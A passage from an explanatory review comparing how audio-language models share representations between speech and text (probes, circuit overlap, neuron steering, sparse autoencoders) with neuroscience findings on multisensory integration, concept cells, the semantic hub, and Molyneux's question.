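The lens is the same in every row, so its bias toward text can't explain the high scores. Neither text training alone nor mixed data alone led the model to represent speech as text. The last row agrees with what Serra and colleagues found for images, although a model that starts from random weights may also just be worse at language. Models with more readable words also scored higher on spoken facts (a rank correlation of 0.70). Sternberg and colleagues did not change the text-like activations, so it is unknown whether the models use them.

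A text model may already represent pronunciation in a way that speech input could reuse. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) found that a linear probe could recover the phonemes of about 96% of single-token words from Llama 3.2's embeddings, compared with 42% for random embeddings. The model had learned how words sound from text alone, through spelling, rhymes and other written evidence.

Whether audio vectors resemble words when they enter the language model depends on the adapter. *Bridging the Modality Gap* (2025) looked up the text embeddings nearest to each audio vector for a sample recording. These embeddings matched the transcript in meaning or sound when the adapter was designed to bring audio closer to the embedding table, but were mostly irrelevant with a standard adapter, as with GPT-J's image inputs.

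Circuits for speech and text overlap more than those for images and text. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) applied the method of Nikankin and colleagues to two audio-language models, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, using sentences presented as text and as synthesised speech. The corrected overlap was 54 to 68% at the positions of the question and 66 to 89% at the answer, compared with 12% and 38% for images and text. The spoken and written inputs contained exactly the same words, which probably explains much of the difference.

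At the data positions, the overlap was about 1% in Qwen2-Audio but more than 40% in Ultravox. Even so, swapping the speech and text parts at these positions reduced performance to nearly the level of random components. Speech and text circuits can therefore share many components without those components having the same function in both.

### Neurons for a voice and its description

Lin and colleagues looked for shared neurons as well as similar vectors. For each label $c$, such as "angry", they computed how much more active a neuron is for that label than for the others:

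$$s(c) = \mu(c) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{c' \neq c} \mu(c'),$$

where $\mu$ is the neuron's mean activation and $n$ the number of labels. A neuron with a mean of 3 for angry voices and 1 for each of the others scores 2. One with a mean of 9 for every emotion scores 0, although it would dominate a cosine similarity. They ranked neurons separately for recordings and for written descriptions, and kept those near the top of both lists.

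In one of the models, the overlap between the lists (IoU) averaged 0.09 to 0.13, which for two lists of 100 neurons means about 17 to 23 in common. Two lists drawn at random from the model's roughly half a million neurons would share about 0.02 neurons on average. Matching labels also shared significantly more neurons than mismatched ones in every case Lin and colleagues could test.

They then steered these neurons while the model listened to a recording, using a direction computed only from the written descriptions. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, this increased the likelihood of the chosen answer significantly more than steering random neurons did for 35 of 48 labels. Steering could make Qwen2.5-Omni answer "happy" for every silent clip, compared with 20% of clips without steering and 45% with the best random set of neurons.

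Silence contains no emotion, so this result is stronger evidence that the neurons control the answer than that they recognize emotion in a voice. Removing the neurons tests recognition. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on emotion began to fall after about 1,600 of the shared neurons were removed, while accuracy on unrelated tasks did not fall until about 72,000 were removed. Wu's test did not include this step, and the result supports both the same-unit and the same-effect claims for sound.

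The evidence is weaker for features that existed before the model was trained on audio. The language models in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 had been trained on audio. Only DeSTA2.5-Audio kept its language model frozen, and steering worked for only 7 of 24 labels in that model. Removing the shared neurons had a selective effect for emotion and gender, but not for animal sounds or spoken language. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a written transcript of any speech and uses a different language model, so freezing may not explain the weaker results.

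Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have so far revealed less about sharing in audio models. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found many latents in the early and middle layers that fire for both text and speech. Some respond to the same word in both forms. At layer 20, however, automatic descriptions of these mixed latents predicted their activity only slightly better than chance (0.56, where chance is 0.5), while descriptions of text latents scored 0.92. As with images, a latent that fires for both modalities often has no clear shared meaning.

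### Tone of voice

A transcript leaves out how a person speaks. English has words for whispering or sounding sad, but a whispered sentence and a shouted one have the same transcript. If the language model can use tone, it has to get that information through the audio encoder.

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained SAEs on every encoder layer of HuBERT and of Whisper, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech. They found latents for laughter, sighs and whispering. Accent was spread across many more latents, and erasing it took about 2,000 of the 6,144. Whisper also represents speech in different languages similarly, mainly in its later layers, according to *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025). But even within one modality, two networks can divide the same input into quite different features. In the last layer of HuBERT and Whisper,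 only 180 latents had a counterpart in the other model that fired on largely the same sounds, while two SAEs trained on HuBERT with different random seeds had more than 3,000.

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced information about speaking style through whole systems. They used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. They trained linear probes to identify the style and tested them on new speakers, where random guessing would be right 14% of the time.

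| Model | Probe, best encoder layer | Probe, entering the language model | Probe, last layer | Style correct in the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82% | about 80% | about 80% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 84% | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| Chroma | 85% | 58% | 60% | 23% |

Probes can detect speaking style throughout Qwen2-Audio, but style hardly affects its answers. The model described only 1% of whispered clips as whispered, compared with 94% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The two have similar encoders and related language models, but Qwen2.5-Omni was also trained to produce speech, which may have led it to keep track of style. The gap between probes and answers is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the probes were limited to seven labels while the models described the tone freely. Some of those labels, such as "enunciated", are words few people would use unprompted.

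Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, avoided this problem by asking about specific categories, such as whether a sentence was a question or a statement. They applied the logit lens where the model gives its answer. In 8 of 11 combinations of model and task, the lens separated the categories well in the late layers. The models had therefore aligned tone with the directions for words like "question", at least when prompted for them. But in 7 of the 11, the recording improved the answers less than a written note about the speaker's tone did. Adding the direction for a category, or copying an activation from another recording, shifted answers towards that category in general, as predicted, but did not restore the right answer for each clip.

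Emphasis is a mixed case because readers can partly guess from a sentence which word a speaker will stress. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) cites probes that found information about emphasis in the middle layers of BERT, a text-only model, and tests in which audio-language models did little better than chance when asked which word was stressed.

Activations can carry tone of voice even when they look entirely like text. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) represented each recording as a small selection of the language model's text tokens. A classifier given only the counts of these tokens identified the speaker's emotion 63% of the time, compared with 58% for one given Whisper's averaged activations and 24% for always guessing the most common emotion. But the tokens were mostly unrelated word fragments, and a word for an emotion appeared in only 0.08%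 of the selections. The text vectors carried tone without their usual meanings, so an activation's closeness to text tokens does not by itself show that the model has reused the concepts those tokens stand for.

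## How the human brain combines the senses and stores concepts

The theory that gave the semantic hub hypothesis its name holds that one region of the human brain links what a person knows about a thing from sight, sound, touch and language. Research on the brain covers two abilities. One is combining signals that arrive together, as when someone sees a dog open its mouth and hears a bark. The other is using the same representation of a dog whether the person sees the animal, hears it or reads the word. Only the second corresponds to reuse in an artificial network, and an animal could have the first without the second. Neuroscientists understand the first in more detail. For the second, they have found single neurons that respond to both a person's face and name, but these neurons are few, fire late and probably serve memory more than recognition.

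### Neurons that add a sound to a flash

The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, helps turn the eyes and head towards events. Many of its neurons receive signals from more than one sense. *Convergent approaches toward the study of multisensory perception* (2013) summarises Stein and Meredith's findings on how these neurons combine the signals. When a light and a sound come from about the same place at about the same time, the neuron usually responds much more strongly than to either alone. The response shrinks as the two move apart in space or time, and a mismatched pair can suppress it, according to *Exploring the effectiveness of auditory, visual, and audio-visual sensory cues*. This makes sense because two signals from the same place and moment probably have the same cause.

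The proportional gain is largest for weak signals, a pattern known as inverse effectiveness. A common measure compares the response to both signals with the stronger of the two single responses:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{R_{\text{both}} - R_{\text{best}}}{R_{\text{best}}}.$$

Suppose a neuron fires 2 spikes (brief electrical pulses) in response to a faint flash, 1 in response to a faint sound, and 6 when the two occur together. The gain over the flash alone is 200%, and the combined response is twice the sum of the separate responses. If a bright flash produces 10 spikes, a loud sound 8, and both together 13, the gain is only 30%, and the combined response is below the sum of 18.

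Part of this pattern could come from measuring the gain as a percentage, because one extra spike is a 50% gain on a response of 2 but only a 10% gain on a response of 10. *Nonlinear response speedup in bimodal visual-olfactory object identification* cites a similar suspicion that inverse effectiveness in behavioural experiments may be largely a statistical artifact. However, there is evidence of a real mechanism in single cells. Truszkowski, Carrillo and colleagues (2017), in *A cellular mechanism for inverse effectiveness in multisensory integration*, studied the corresponding brain structure in tadpoles and linked the effect to the nonlinear way a neuron sums inputs from different senses.

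A neuron of this kind responds to both light and sound, so it meets the same-unit criterion in a narrow sense. But none of these results depends on what the event is. A bark and a slammed door from the same spot could have the same effect, so we can't learn from the neuron how the brain represents dogs.

### Weighing sight against touch

Combining the senses also requires deciding how far to trust each one. Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, tested a simple rule for this. If vision gives an estimate $S_V$ of an object's height and touch gives $S_H$, the combined estimate is a weighted average:

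$$\hat{S} = w_V S_V + w_H S_H, \qquad w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_H^2}, \qquad w_H = 1 - w_V.$$

Here $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_H^2$ are the variances of the two estimates, which measure how much each would vary over repeated looks or touches. If neither sense is biased, any weights that add up to 1 give a combined estimate that is right on average, so the best weights are those that minimize its variance. If the errors are independent, that variance is $w_V^2\sigma_V^2 + (1-w_V)^2\sigma_H^2$, and setting its derivative with respect to $w_V$ to zero gives the rule.

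Suppose visual estimates have a standard deviation of 2 mm and touch estimates one of 4 mm. The variances are 4 and 16, so vision gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. If an object looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 52 = 56.8 mm. Its variance is 0.64 × 4 + 0.04 × 16 = 3.2, compared with 4 for vision alone, so adding touch improves the estimate even though touch is less reliable.

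Ernst and Banks asked four people to judge which of two raised ridges was taller. The participants saw each ridge in a mirror while two robotic devices pushed back against their thumb and index finger. This setup could make a ridge look up to 6 mm taller or shorter than it felt, and none of the participants noticed. Ernst and Banks also varied the noise in the visual depth across four levels. They measured the smallest height difference that people could reliably detect with each sense alone. It was about 8.5% of the ridge's height for touch, and ranged from 4% without noise to 20% with the most noise for vision. The weight of vision should therefore fall from about 0.82 to 0.15 under the rule. People's judgements shifted from vision towards touch much as predicted, and with both senses they detected differences about as small as the rule allows. The noise changed at random from trial to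 trial, so the brain must have set the weights within the one second that each ridge was present.

This is precise evidence about how the brain combines sight and touch, but it does not imply that the two senses share neurons. In the mechanism that Ernst and Banks suggest, separate visual and touch neurons each respond most strongly to a certain height, and the brain multiplies the two patterns of activity. A blurred image spreads the visual activity over more heights, so the product peaks closer to the height that touch indicates, and no neuron has to calculate a weight. The two populations only need to be aligned by height. Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Sensory Information*, also found that people cannot avoid merging two cues from one sense but can avoid merging cues from different senses, which suggests that the brain keeps separate estimates from eye and hand.

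The rule also applies within a single sense. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, found that people optimally weight two cues from touch, the curve of a disk against the fingertips and the distance between the fingers. *From Near-Optimal Bayesian Integration to Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) demonstrates that an artificial network modeling multisensory neurons can also come close to the rule. Combining cues well is therefore weak evidence that a person or a network represents concepts independently of the senses.

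### Single neurons for a person and a name

Most evidence about how the brain stores concepts comes from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in a patient's brain for a week or so to find where the seizures begin, and fine wires at the electrode tips record the activity of individual neurons. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) used such recordings from the medial temporal lobe of eight patients. This region includes the hippocampus and is central to memory.

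In the first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, six times each for one second. The researchers then quickly looked for pictures that had made any neuron respond. In a second session, they showed three to eight different views of the people and things in those pictures, along with some others. To count as a response, a neuron's activity had to exceed its resting level by five standard deviations.

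| Units | Number |
|---|---|
| Recorded | 993 |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 |
| Responded to different pictures of the same person or thing | 51 |
| Responded to a person or thing and its written name, but to no other name | 8 |

Only 343 of the 993 units were clearly single neurons, and the rest were mixtures of several neurons that the software could not separate. The last row is somewhat low because the researchers showed written names in only 18 of the 21 sessions.

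Quian Quiroga and colleagues identified invariant units by calculating how well a unit's spike count separated pictures of, say, one actress from all other pictures. The score (the area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a random picture of her produces more spikes than a random picture of something else. It is 0.5 if the spike count doesn't distinguish her pictures from the others and 1 if it separates them perfectly. A unit counted as invariant if its score was higher than the scores for 99 equally large random groups of pictures. The median score of the 51 invariant units was 0.94.

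One unit in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and was almost silent otherwise. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry". It did not fire for other people dressed as Catwoman. A third unit, which combined signals from several cells, responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the response matched what the patient believed the building was.

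The 2005 experiment presented the written name as an image, as with CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, so it shows a link between two visual forms. The same group's *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009) added names spoken by a computer. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes one hippocampal neuron from that study, which fired for three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg. The 2009 study also found that responses were more independent of the form of input in later regions of the medial temporal lobe than in earlier ones, and that such a response can develop within a day or two.

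### How similar the responses to a face and a name are

These studies presented each picture only six times, which was enough to show that a neuron responded to both a face and a name, but not whether it responded in the same way. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) used 30 presentations. It recorded 450 units in six patients, who were presented with three pictures of each person, the written name and the spoken name. Thirty-five units responded to a total of 47 identities (a person counts once for each unit that responded). For 77% of the identities, the unit responded consistently to the different pictures. It responded to the written name for 38%, to the spoken name for 45%, and to all three forms for 28%.

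They then took pairs of stimuli that had both caused a response in the same unit and tested whether the two responses differed.

| Pair | Different strength | Different timing |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures of the same person | 20% | 8% |
| Picture and written name | 35% | 44% |
| Picture and spoken name | 37% | 55% |

The responses to names usually came later than those to pictures. A decoder using the spike count from a single trial could distinguish between pictures of the same person in only 7 of the 35 units. So these cells discard most of the difference between two photographs of a person, but keep more of the difference between a photograph and a name. Rey and colleagues suggest that keeping this difference lets people remember whether they saw an event or heard about it.

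They estimate that about 80% of the cells that fire for one picture of a person also fire for another picture of that person, and about 40% fire for the person's name. About 4% fire for a different person closely associated with the first, such as Hillary Clinton after Bill Clinton, and below 1% for an unrelated person. To compare these figures roughly with directions in artificial networks, we can count each cell as either on or off and assume that every stimulus turns on the same number of cells. The cosine between two patterns then equals the share of cells they have in common, so two pictures of the same person would have a cosine of 0.8, and a picture and a name 0.4. On this estimate, the brain's patterns for a face and a name are clearly related but far from identical, as are CLIP's image and text directions for baseball.

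The 40% applies only to cells that respond to pictures. The researchers chose the people for the main experiment based on a screening session that used only pictures, so they had little chance of finding a cell that responds to a name alone. The share of name-responsive cells that also respond to the face could be much higher or lower than 40%.

### What else the cells respond to

A session lasts about half an hour, so researchers can test each cell's response to only about a hundred things. Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued that each cell probably represents more than one thing, because otherwise they would have been very unlikely to choose a picture that a cell responded to. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that a familiar concept activates about 0.2% of cells in this region. An average cell would then respond to 0.2% of the concepts a person knows, or 20 concepts for someone who knows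 10,000 people, places and things.

When one neuron responds to several concepts, they are often related. The Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Similarly, CLIP's Trump neuron also responds to Mike Pence. But researchers can run a large dataset through CLIP and record every neuron, including weak activations. In a patient, they record a few dozen cells at a time, at sites doctors chose for clinical reasons, while showing the patient mostly pictures of celebrities, relatives and landmarks.

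### Late responses and memory

The cells in the 2005 study began to fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared. *Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing* (Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues, 2008) interprets differences in timing between parts of the medial temporal lobe as a sign that this region processes pictures in stages. Neurons elsewhere in the brain can respond sooner, after about 170 milliseconds for a written word and about 50 for speech.

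People who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides provide stronger evidence about what the cells do. They can usually still perceive images normally but have trouble forming new memories, so recognising a face does not seem to require these cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues propose that the cells turn what a person perceives into more abstract memories. In the terms used for artificial networks, concept cells satisfy the same-unit claim. The same-effect claim is untested, and any shared effect is more likely to be on what the person later remembers than on what they see.

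### Neurons for reading and listening

In *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons*, Lakretz, Friedmann and colleagues (2026) looked for shared neurons in the brain's language areas by recording more than 1,000 neurons in 21 patients who read and heard the same 152 sentences. Some neurons in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responded only to written words. One preferred words with the letters k, v, w, y or z, which all contain a V shape. Neurons in the superior temporal gyrus responded only to speech, and a nearby neuron preferred the "sh" sound. Some neurons in the middle temporal and inferior frontal areas responded to both written and spoken sentences.

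This order, with separate early and shared later processing, resembles the circuits for speech and text in the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio, but the evidence for shared content is weaker. Lakretz and colleagues fitted one model to each neuron's activity during reading and another to its activity during listening, and called the neuron amodal if both predicted it well. Both models can predict well even if the neuron encodes reading and listening differently, as with separately fitted probes. The features that mattered for a neuron did often differ between reading and listening. One cell fired slightly more for questions than for statements, whether read or heard, but no neuron was strongly selective for a single higher-level feature. Reviewers at the journal eLife called the evidence incomplete, partly because it lacked a strict test across modalities.

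Finding that both kinds of input activate the same area would be even weaker evidence. *Revealing the co-existence of written and spoken language coding neural populations* (Wang, Dubarry and colleagues, 2025) reports that an area specialised for written words contains neural populations for both written and spoken language. A measurement of such an area as a whole would show a response to both, even if different populations responded to each.

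### A hub in the temporal lobe

The hub-and-spoke model is the best-known account of where the brain stores general knowledge, such as the fact that zebras have stripes and live in Africa. Patterson, Nestor and Rogers set it out in 2007, and Lambon Ralph and colleagues revised it in 2017. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* (2014) describes each sensory, motor or language region as a spoke that represents its own kind of information, such as an elephant's shape, smell, movement or name. The spokes all connect to a hub in the anterior (front) part of both temporal lobes, which combines their information into a representation that isn't specific to any one sense. If someone sees an elephant's outline, the hub can help retrieve its name and the way it moves.

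Connections between the spokes could retrieve a name without a hub, so the argument for a hub is that it can represent how similar concepts are. *Fractionating the anterior temporal lobe* (2017) points out that a flute and a violin have few visible features in common, yet people readily treat them as the same sort of thing. A hub that learns from all the features at once can represent this similarity, which would be lost if each sense stored only its own features.

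The main evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which the anterior temporal lobes gradually waste away. In 1975, Elizabeth Warrington described three patients who were losing their knowledge of objects and words, while their memory for events and much of their other thinking remained intact. They lost specific knowledge before general knowledge, according to *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* (2025). A patient may call a zebra a horse and be puzzled by the stripes. Early on, a patient may still recognise that a robin is a bird but not that an ostrich is, and later may not recognise any bird as one. Later studies found that patients had trouble with words, pictures, sounds, smells and actions.

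If a hub represents similar things by similar patterns, damage to it would cause confusion between similar things before dissimilar ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patterns for "horse" and "zebra" are 1 unit apart and those for "horse" and "whale" are 6 apart. A person with damage that shifts each pattern by 2 units will often mistake a horse for a zebra, but not for a whale.

Semantic dementia is the closest human counterpart to an ablation that impairs a network's answers in several modalities at once, but it is a much cruder test. Researchers can remove neurons from a network, restore them, and repeat the test with randomly chosen neurons. The disease spreads over years, destroys connections as well as cells, and gives the rest of the brain time to adapt.

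For this reason, researchers disagree about which damage causes the symptoms. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* (2019) found that problems with naming and understanding words correlated strongly with shrinkage of the left fusiform gyrus, which some researchers consider a better candidate for the hub. Others think that patients mainly lose the meanings of words, in which case the anterior temporal lobe would link perception to language instead of storing concepts. In *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024) asked patients to draw objects from their names alone, so failure could come from losing the word or from losing knowledge of the object. The hub also may not be uniform. *Fractionating the anterior temporal lobe* found that parts of it respond differently depending on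 whether the input is seen or heard.

### Concepts spread over the senses

On the rival view, the concept of a hammer consists of connections between the areas that represent its shape, its sound and the movement of using it, with no hub. Evidence for this view comes from sensory areas that respond to words. In *Semantic Grounding of Novel Spoken Words in the Primary Visual Cortex*, people learned new spoken words, some of which they heard with pictures of one kind of animal, such as four different cats. Afterwards, hearing these words activated even the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. Words learned for actions activated it less.

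This activity need not be part of the word's meaning. *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* (2025) proposes that higher regions find the meaning first and then send the physical details back to visual areas. Similarly, finding a concept in a model with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Brain damage provides some evidence that sensory and motor areas contribute to meaning. According to *Concepts, Control, and Context* (2018), damage to areas that represent actions is especially harmful to knowledge of tools.

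The hub-and-spoke model can also explain that result, because it includes the spokes. Both sides therefore accept that knowledge is widely distributed, but they disagree about whether the brain also needs a hub. Words like "truth" and "justice", which have no obvious sensory features, are hard to explain without one. Antonio Damasio proposed a third model, in which many convergence zones in different parts of the brain each combine particular kinds of information.

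### Two maps that meet at the edge of visual cortex

Popham and colleagues published evidence in 2021 that favours several meeting points over a single one. *Investigating Relationships Between Semantic Representations in the Human Brain* (Popham, 2021) describes the experiment. Eleven people watched two hours of short silent film clips and listened to ten stories of 10 to 15 minutes each while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains. The researchers described every second of film in words, then represented these descriptions and the words of the stories using the same 985 numerical features, based on which words tend to occur together. For each small block of brain tissue (a voxel), they fitted one model to predict its activity from the films and another to predict it from the stories. The fitted weights show what the voxel responds to in each case.

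Patches of the brain just behind the front edge of visual cortex respond to particular categories in films, and patches just in front of that edge respond to the same categories in stories. In all 11 people studied, an area that responds to seeing places was next to one that responds to descriptions of places, and the same was true for faces and body parts.

To search the whole border, Popham laid strips 25 mm long across the surface in all directions. Along each strip, one straight line described how the response to a category in films changed, and another how the response to it in stories changed. If the slopes $v$ and $l$ have opposite signs and the lines cross, the score is in essence

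$$S = \min\!\left(\left|\frac{v}{l}\right|, \left|\frac{l}{v}\right|\right) \cdot \frac{|v| + |l|}{2}.$$

If the response to filmed places falls from 0.8 to 0.2 along a strip while the response to described places rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the slopes are −0.6 and 0.6, and the score is 0.6. If the response to films stays flat, the score is zero. To control for the possibility that any strong visual area lies near some strong language area, Popham compared each strip with versions in which data from elsewhere replaced one of the two modalities. Popham developed the method on five participants and tested it on the other six.

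Almost every category in the films had a matching patch for language. Popham concludes that visual information probably enters the language system through many parallel channels along the border, not only through the anterior temporal lobe. Popham infers these channels from position, because nearby areas are more likely to be connected, but the study did not measure connections. It also can't rule out a hub in the anterior temporal lobes, where the scanner's signal was poor. Popham suggests that both accounts may be right, with the border linking what a person currently sees to language and the hub giving access to stored knowledge.

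The main result counts against the same-unit claim at this border. Pictures and descriptions of places activate neighbouring tissue, and the two maps correspond but do not coincide. Further from the border, in the precuneus and the angular gyrus, Popham found voxels that responded to similar content in films and stories. But each voxel was about 20 cubic millimetres and held hundreds of thousands of neurons, so separate populations within a voxel, one responding to films and the other to stories, could produce the same result.

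### Testing the brain with artificial networks

A stricter method is to fit a decoder on one modality and test it on the other, as with probes in networks. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2026) cites work in which decoders of activity in high-level visual areas performed well for both pictures and written captions. Some of the activity pattern for a scene therefore also appears when people read about it. Tang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Brain encoding models based on multimodal transformers can transfer*, did the reverse, predicting brain responses from the activations of a network trained on images and text. They found that a model fitted to one modality could predict responses to the other. This is possible only if the brain's responses at least partly follow the features that the network shares between images and text.

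Networks trained only on text can predict visual responses too. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned*, report that activity in high-level visual areas matches the representations of large language models. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, found that language models also accurately predict visual responses in monkeys, which have no human language. The match therefore more likely reflects the structure of the world that both vision and text describe than an effect of language on human vision. The Platonic representation hypothesis proposes a similar explanation for artificial networks. Two systems can in this way arrange concepts similarly without sharing any parts.

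## What happens when a brain receives a new kind of input

Most adults have spent decades seeing, touching and hearing the same things, so recordings from their brains can't show whether the links between the senses existed before that experience or developed from it. A cleaner test needs a brain that has developed with one kind of input and then receives another, much as a trained language model receives an image encoder. Children born blind who later gain sight seem unable at first to recognise by eye a shape they know by touch, but they can learn to within days. In ferrets with rerouted nerves, the auditory cortex can process signals from the eyes. Visual areas in blind people respond to touch and sound, and researchers dispute whether those areas have taken on a new function or are performing their original one on a different input.

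### Molyneux's question

In 1688 the Irish politician William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which was which by looking if they suddenly gained sight. Locke and Molyneux thought the person could not, while Leibniz thought they could (Spence and Di Stefano, 2024, *Old and new versions of the Molyneux question*).

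Schwenkler (2015), in a commentary on Altieri's article *Multimodal Theories of Recognition and Their Relation to Molyneux's Question*, explains that a positive answer to Molyneux's question requires more than innate concepts. Someone could have an innate concept of a sphere and still fail to recognize one by sight if there were no innate connection between the new visual signal and that concept. In a vision-language model, the adapter provides the connection between visual signals and concepts.

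Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues published the best-known test in 2011. They worked with five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind since birth from cataracts or clouded corneas. Before surgery, the patients could tell light from dark but could not make out any shapes. Within 48 hours of the first operation, each of them felt or saw a shape that looked like a few toy bricks stuck together, then had to pick it out from a pair. Cheng (2015), in *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux’s Question Empirically*, gives the average scores:

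| First shape | Pair to choose from | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| felt | felt | 98% |
| seen | seen | 92% |
| felt | seen | 58% |

If each of the five patients was tested on all 20 pairs of shapes, together they gave about 58 right answers out of 100 when matching touch to sight. Guessing would average 50 and would do at least as well as the patients about one time in 15. The result rules out good immediate transfer, but a weak ability, with a true success rate of perhaps 65%, could easily have produced the same score.

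Three of the five later retook the touch-to-sight test with new shapes, without any training in between, and their average rose to about 80%. Only one of them was retested within five days, the interval that accounts of the study often give. The other two were retested after 7 days and 20 weeks, respectively.

### Whether the children could see the shapes

Schwenkler objected that the children may not have been able to see the solid shapes well enough for a fair test. Held's team had tried to prevent this by using shapes 6 to 20 degrees wide, while the smallest detail the children could resolve was between 0.24 and 0.54 degrees. The children also matched one seen shape to another almost perfectly. But they saw the shapes from a single angle, so they could have matched them by shadow, rough outline or number of lines, without seeing a three-dimensional object that they could compare with something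 felt.

Spence and Di Stefano consider this explanation reasonable but add that the near-perfect visual matching still needs explaining. They also cite a patient with restored sight who identified solid shapes perfectly when the images included cues from motion. Held's team also argued that better vision is unlikely to explain an improvement within days, because other studies suggest that newly sighted people take months to learn to divide a scene into objects. The team thought it more likely that the children had learned to connect simple features that they could both see and feel, such as corners and curves. This argument applies to the two children who had the second test within a week, but not to the third.

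A better test is hard to design. Schwenkler suggested letting the objects or the children move, or using simpler or flat shapes. Cheng points out that flat shapes are easier to recognise by sight but harder by touch, because many blind children struggle to recognise even a circle or a square from raised lines.

Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023), in *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, tested two boys in Ethiopia who were born with cataracts in both eyes. Four or five days after surgery, each correctly matched a wooden block he felt in an opaque bag to one of two visible shapes in 9 of 10 trials. A child who guessed would score this well about 1% of the time. The boys' reported eyesight was far sharper than that of Held's patients, which supports the objection that poor vision limited the earlier group's performance. But four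 days may be long enough to learn the link between touch and sight, so the result doesn't show immediate recognition.

The clearest positive answer comes from chicks, which can see well as soon as they hatch, even if they have spent their first day in darkness. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) hatched chicks in the dark and left each one for at least 24 hours with either smooth cubes or cubes with protruding metal bolts. Young chicks tend to approach familiar objects. In their first six minutes of light, the chicks could see a cube of each kind but not touch it. Those that had lived with smooth cubes spent 61% of their choice time near the smooth cube, compared with 45% for the others.

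The difference is statistically solid, but it concerns one simple property. An innate link between the feel of bumps and the sight of edges would be enough to produce it, even if the chicks did not represent the whole shape. The analysis also leaves out 31 of the 103 chicks because they approached neither cube.

Even if newly sighted people immediately recognized by sight the shapes they knew by touch, this wouldn't prove that the two senses share one representation. *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch* discusses the philosopher Gareth Evans's point that two separate representations could have a hard-wired link, so seeing a square for the first time might call up the feel of one. Similarly, in CLIP, an image latent and a text latent for baseball can fire together but have different directions. The paper also argues that if newly sighted people fail to recognize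 the shapes, we can conclude little about everyone else, because people who have always seen may represent shape differently.

### Ferrets with eyes connected to the auditory cortex

In the 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues began rerouting visual input to the auditory cortex in newborn ferrets. They damaged a normal target of the nerve fibres from the eyes and cut the fibres that carry signals from sound to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals on to the primary auditory cortex.

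The auditory cortex normally has a map of sound frequency, which varies along one dimension. Roe, Pallas and colleagues found in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* that the rewired ferrets instead had a two-dimensional map of visual space there. In recordings, they also found that individual cells in this area responded to larger parts of the visual field than cells in normal visual cortex do.

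Many cells also preferred edges of a particular tilt, which is characteristic of the primary visual cortex. One can measure such a preference by recording a cell's response $R(\theta)$ to bars at several angles $\theta$ and computing, in the usual form,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\left|\sum_\theta R(\theta)\,e^{2i\theta}\right|}{\sum_\theta R(\theta)}.$$

The angle is doubled because a bar looks the same after half a turn. If a cell fires 10 spikes for a horizontal bar, 2 for a vertical one and 4 for each diagonal, the diagonals cancel and the selectivity is (10 − 2)/20 = 0.4. Selectivity ranges from 0 for a cell that fires equally for every angle to 1 for a cell that fires for only one.

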